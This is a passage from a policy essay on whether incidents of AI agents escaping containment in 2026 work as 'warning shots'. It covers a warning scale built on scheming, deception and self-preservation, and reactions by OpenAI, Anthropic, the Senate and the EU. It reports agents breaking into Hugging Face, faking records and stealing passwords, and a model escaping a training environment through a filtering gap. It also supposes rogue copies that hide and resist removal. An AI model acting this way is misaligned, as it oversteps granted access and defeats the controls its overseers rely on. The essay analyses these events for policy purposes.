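An essay calling for more research on warning shots includes a demanding standard, under which a warning shot is convincing only if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. Like Kokotajlo's definition, this standard judges a warning only by how people react. A warning that led most policymakers to support strict limits short of a stop would count as a failure. The standard also does not cover when the warning comes. One researcher said that only an AI taking control of a data centre would change his mind, which the essay's author thought would probably be too late.

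A group of researchers who want an immediate halt to work on more capable AI proposed eight conditions for an effective warning. They applied the conditions to pandemics, military AI and attacks on infrastructure, and left escaped AI for later work. The conditions might apply to a limited rogue population as follows.

| Condition | Limited rogue population |
|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | Plausible, since models can already copy themselves to weakly defended servers |
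| It comes in time | Probably, unless AI improves very fast |
| It makes a strong impression | Weak for fraud, strong if it stops fuel or hospital supplies |
| It is sudden | The discovery could be, but the later harm would not |
| It is unexpected | Only at first |
| People attribute it to AI | Uncertain without a captured copy |
| It turns people against further AI development | Uncertain, since they may want stronger AI for defence |
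| A response is ready | Depends on work done beforehand |

Persistence gives people more time to establish who is responsible and to prepare a response, but a population that has been around for five years is no longer sudden or unexpected. It might therefore be most likely to change policy in the first few weeks after its discovery, or after a later event that was much worse than usual.

The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale, published in February 2026, rates the danger but does not specify a response. It uses seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. At level 0, nobody has observed any of them. At level 1 they appear only in research, and at level 2 they appear in isolated incidents in real use. Level 3 covers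 consistent patterns across several real incidents, or two or more indicators in the same system. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down, corrective measures do not work and the harm is large.

Rogue copies that hid, stole computing power and resisted removal would probably reach level 4. They would also meet part of the description of level 5, because corrective measures had failed, but not the part about large-scale harm. This rating is a reasonable way to record a serious event before it has harmed many people. It would help only if governments had agreed in advance what to do at each level.

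The scale still leaves room for judgement. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at level 2. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had faked records and taken other people's passwords. That looks like two indicators in the same system, which would mean level 3. A government that had promised to act at level 3 would have had a strong incentive to argue for level 2.

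### Reactions to the incidents of 2026

Nobody found a persistent rogue population in 2026, so the year's incidents can test these ideas only indirectly. They show how people reacted to agents that attacked real companies without orders but stopped when their developer switched them off. Some of what followed the July break-in would have happened without it.

| Reaction | Evidence about its cause |
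|---|---|
| OpenAI locked away the model that led the attack | Part of its response to the break-in |
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The break-in and, separately, a new model's hacking ability |
| A Senate inquiry, a hearing and a lawsuit | All directly concerned the break-in |
| OpenAI paused training again in September | A separate escape on 20 September |
| The European Commission planned investigations | Incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed |
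| Anthropic delayed a training run | Anthropic said no incident had prompted it |
| Polls found widespread worry about AI | No before-and-after comparison |

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause, announced in August, was the first time the company had halted parts of AI development over safety. OpenAI also added monitoring and other controls that raised the computing cost of some training by an average of 20%, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. At least one company therefore responded to the incident with expensive changes as well as a statement.

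It is less clear that the incident caused all of them. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underlined the urgency. The company had also found that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the attack, reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, at which OpenAI's safety policy required a pause. OpenAI might therefore have stopped some training that summer even if its agents had never left their test environment.

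Earlier signs had prompted much less of a response. The New York Times reported that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests, and that the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible (reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). In late May, a team had also seen agents using the unauthorised message board and the internet. People had noticed the problem and correctly identified its cause, but those in charge did not treat it as serious until another company had suffered. This supports the idea that repeated incidents can work as warnings where the first ones fail.

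OpenAI's August measures did not prevent another escape. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of internet address requests and escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September. The company's kill switch also failed. In response, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models, which suggests that its staff had not simply become used to escapes.

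The Hugging Face hack clearly prompted action in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI on 9 September that "new, disturbing evidence" had led him to open an inquiry, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At his subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots." But the incident did not lead senators to the same policy. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause. Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let rogue agents run loose.

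Kokotajlo also testified, and feared that if a similar incident happened in a year or two, people might not notice until it was too late. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several groups of rogue agents. He proposed more openness and cutting the share of computing that companies use for AI research from about half to perhaps 10%. He said that in a real slowdown, progress towards automating AI research would visibly slow at OpenAI and Anthropic, which in his view had not happened yet.

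Other official reactions were at an early stage. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds pressed the Trump administration in October for federal safety standards and independent tests, including tests of whether models can escape. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and bar companies from building AI that surpasses human cognition, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. The bill comes close to what the policymaker standard requires, but its two sponsors are far short of half of Congress. Two experts quoted in Common Dreams pointed out that the United States also had no agency with both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the break-in.

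Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems, and these incidents seem to have prompted the plan. However, according to The Next Web, some lawyers think the research exemption in the EU's AI law covers such tests.

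Public worry was widespread but harder to link to the incidents. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. To measure the effect of the break-in, pollsters would need answers to the same questions from shortly before July. People who think AI is developing too fast may also be worried about their jobs or electricity bills, and many may not want development to stop.

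Anthropic's delay is the clearest example of a reaction that merely followed the incidents. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The summer's events may have made the delay easier to defend to investors and staff, but nothing in the announcement shows that they caused it.

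Amodei called a six-week delay to a training run "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since a company's other research and its rivals carry on while the training run waits. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. One reader pointed out that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from improving AI's abilities to safety work, which might matter more than the delay.

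### Disagreement about the word "rogue"

Whether people drew the right lesson from the 2026 incidents depends partly on what went wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus refers to "so-called rogue agents (which actually do what they are programmed to do)". He blames a greedy company and a government that did nothing to stop it, and thinks OpenAI should replace its management. On this view, calling the agents "rogue" is misleading because it blames the software instead of the people who ran the tests.

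The companies' accounts partly support his view. OpenAI said its models were pursuing the goal of the test, and Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals of their own in three incidents it disclosed, according to Virtualization Review (2026). But no programmer had written instructions to break into Hugging Face, and some of the agents reasoned that the attack was probably outside their task before joining in. An agent can act outside anyone's control without rebelling, and its developer can still be fully responsible, as the owner of a dangerous dog is when it gets out.

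Some security experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think people can test and largely control the risks of language models with familiar security measures and policy choices. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that software test environments are "notoriously insecure", and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect important systems from the internet. OpenAI's test environment was never fully sealed, because the company had let its models connect to a service for downloading software.

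OpenAI's view of the break-in changed during the summer. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The researchers who investigated the agents also thought better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

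There is evidence for both lessons. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and controls that its public ChatGPT service uses, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. These results are encouraging for AI that runs on its developer's computers, but an escaped copy would run without those instructions, and nobody at the company would be reading its reasoning.
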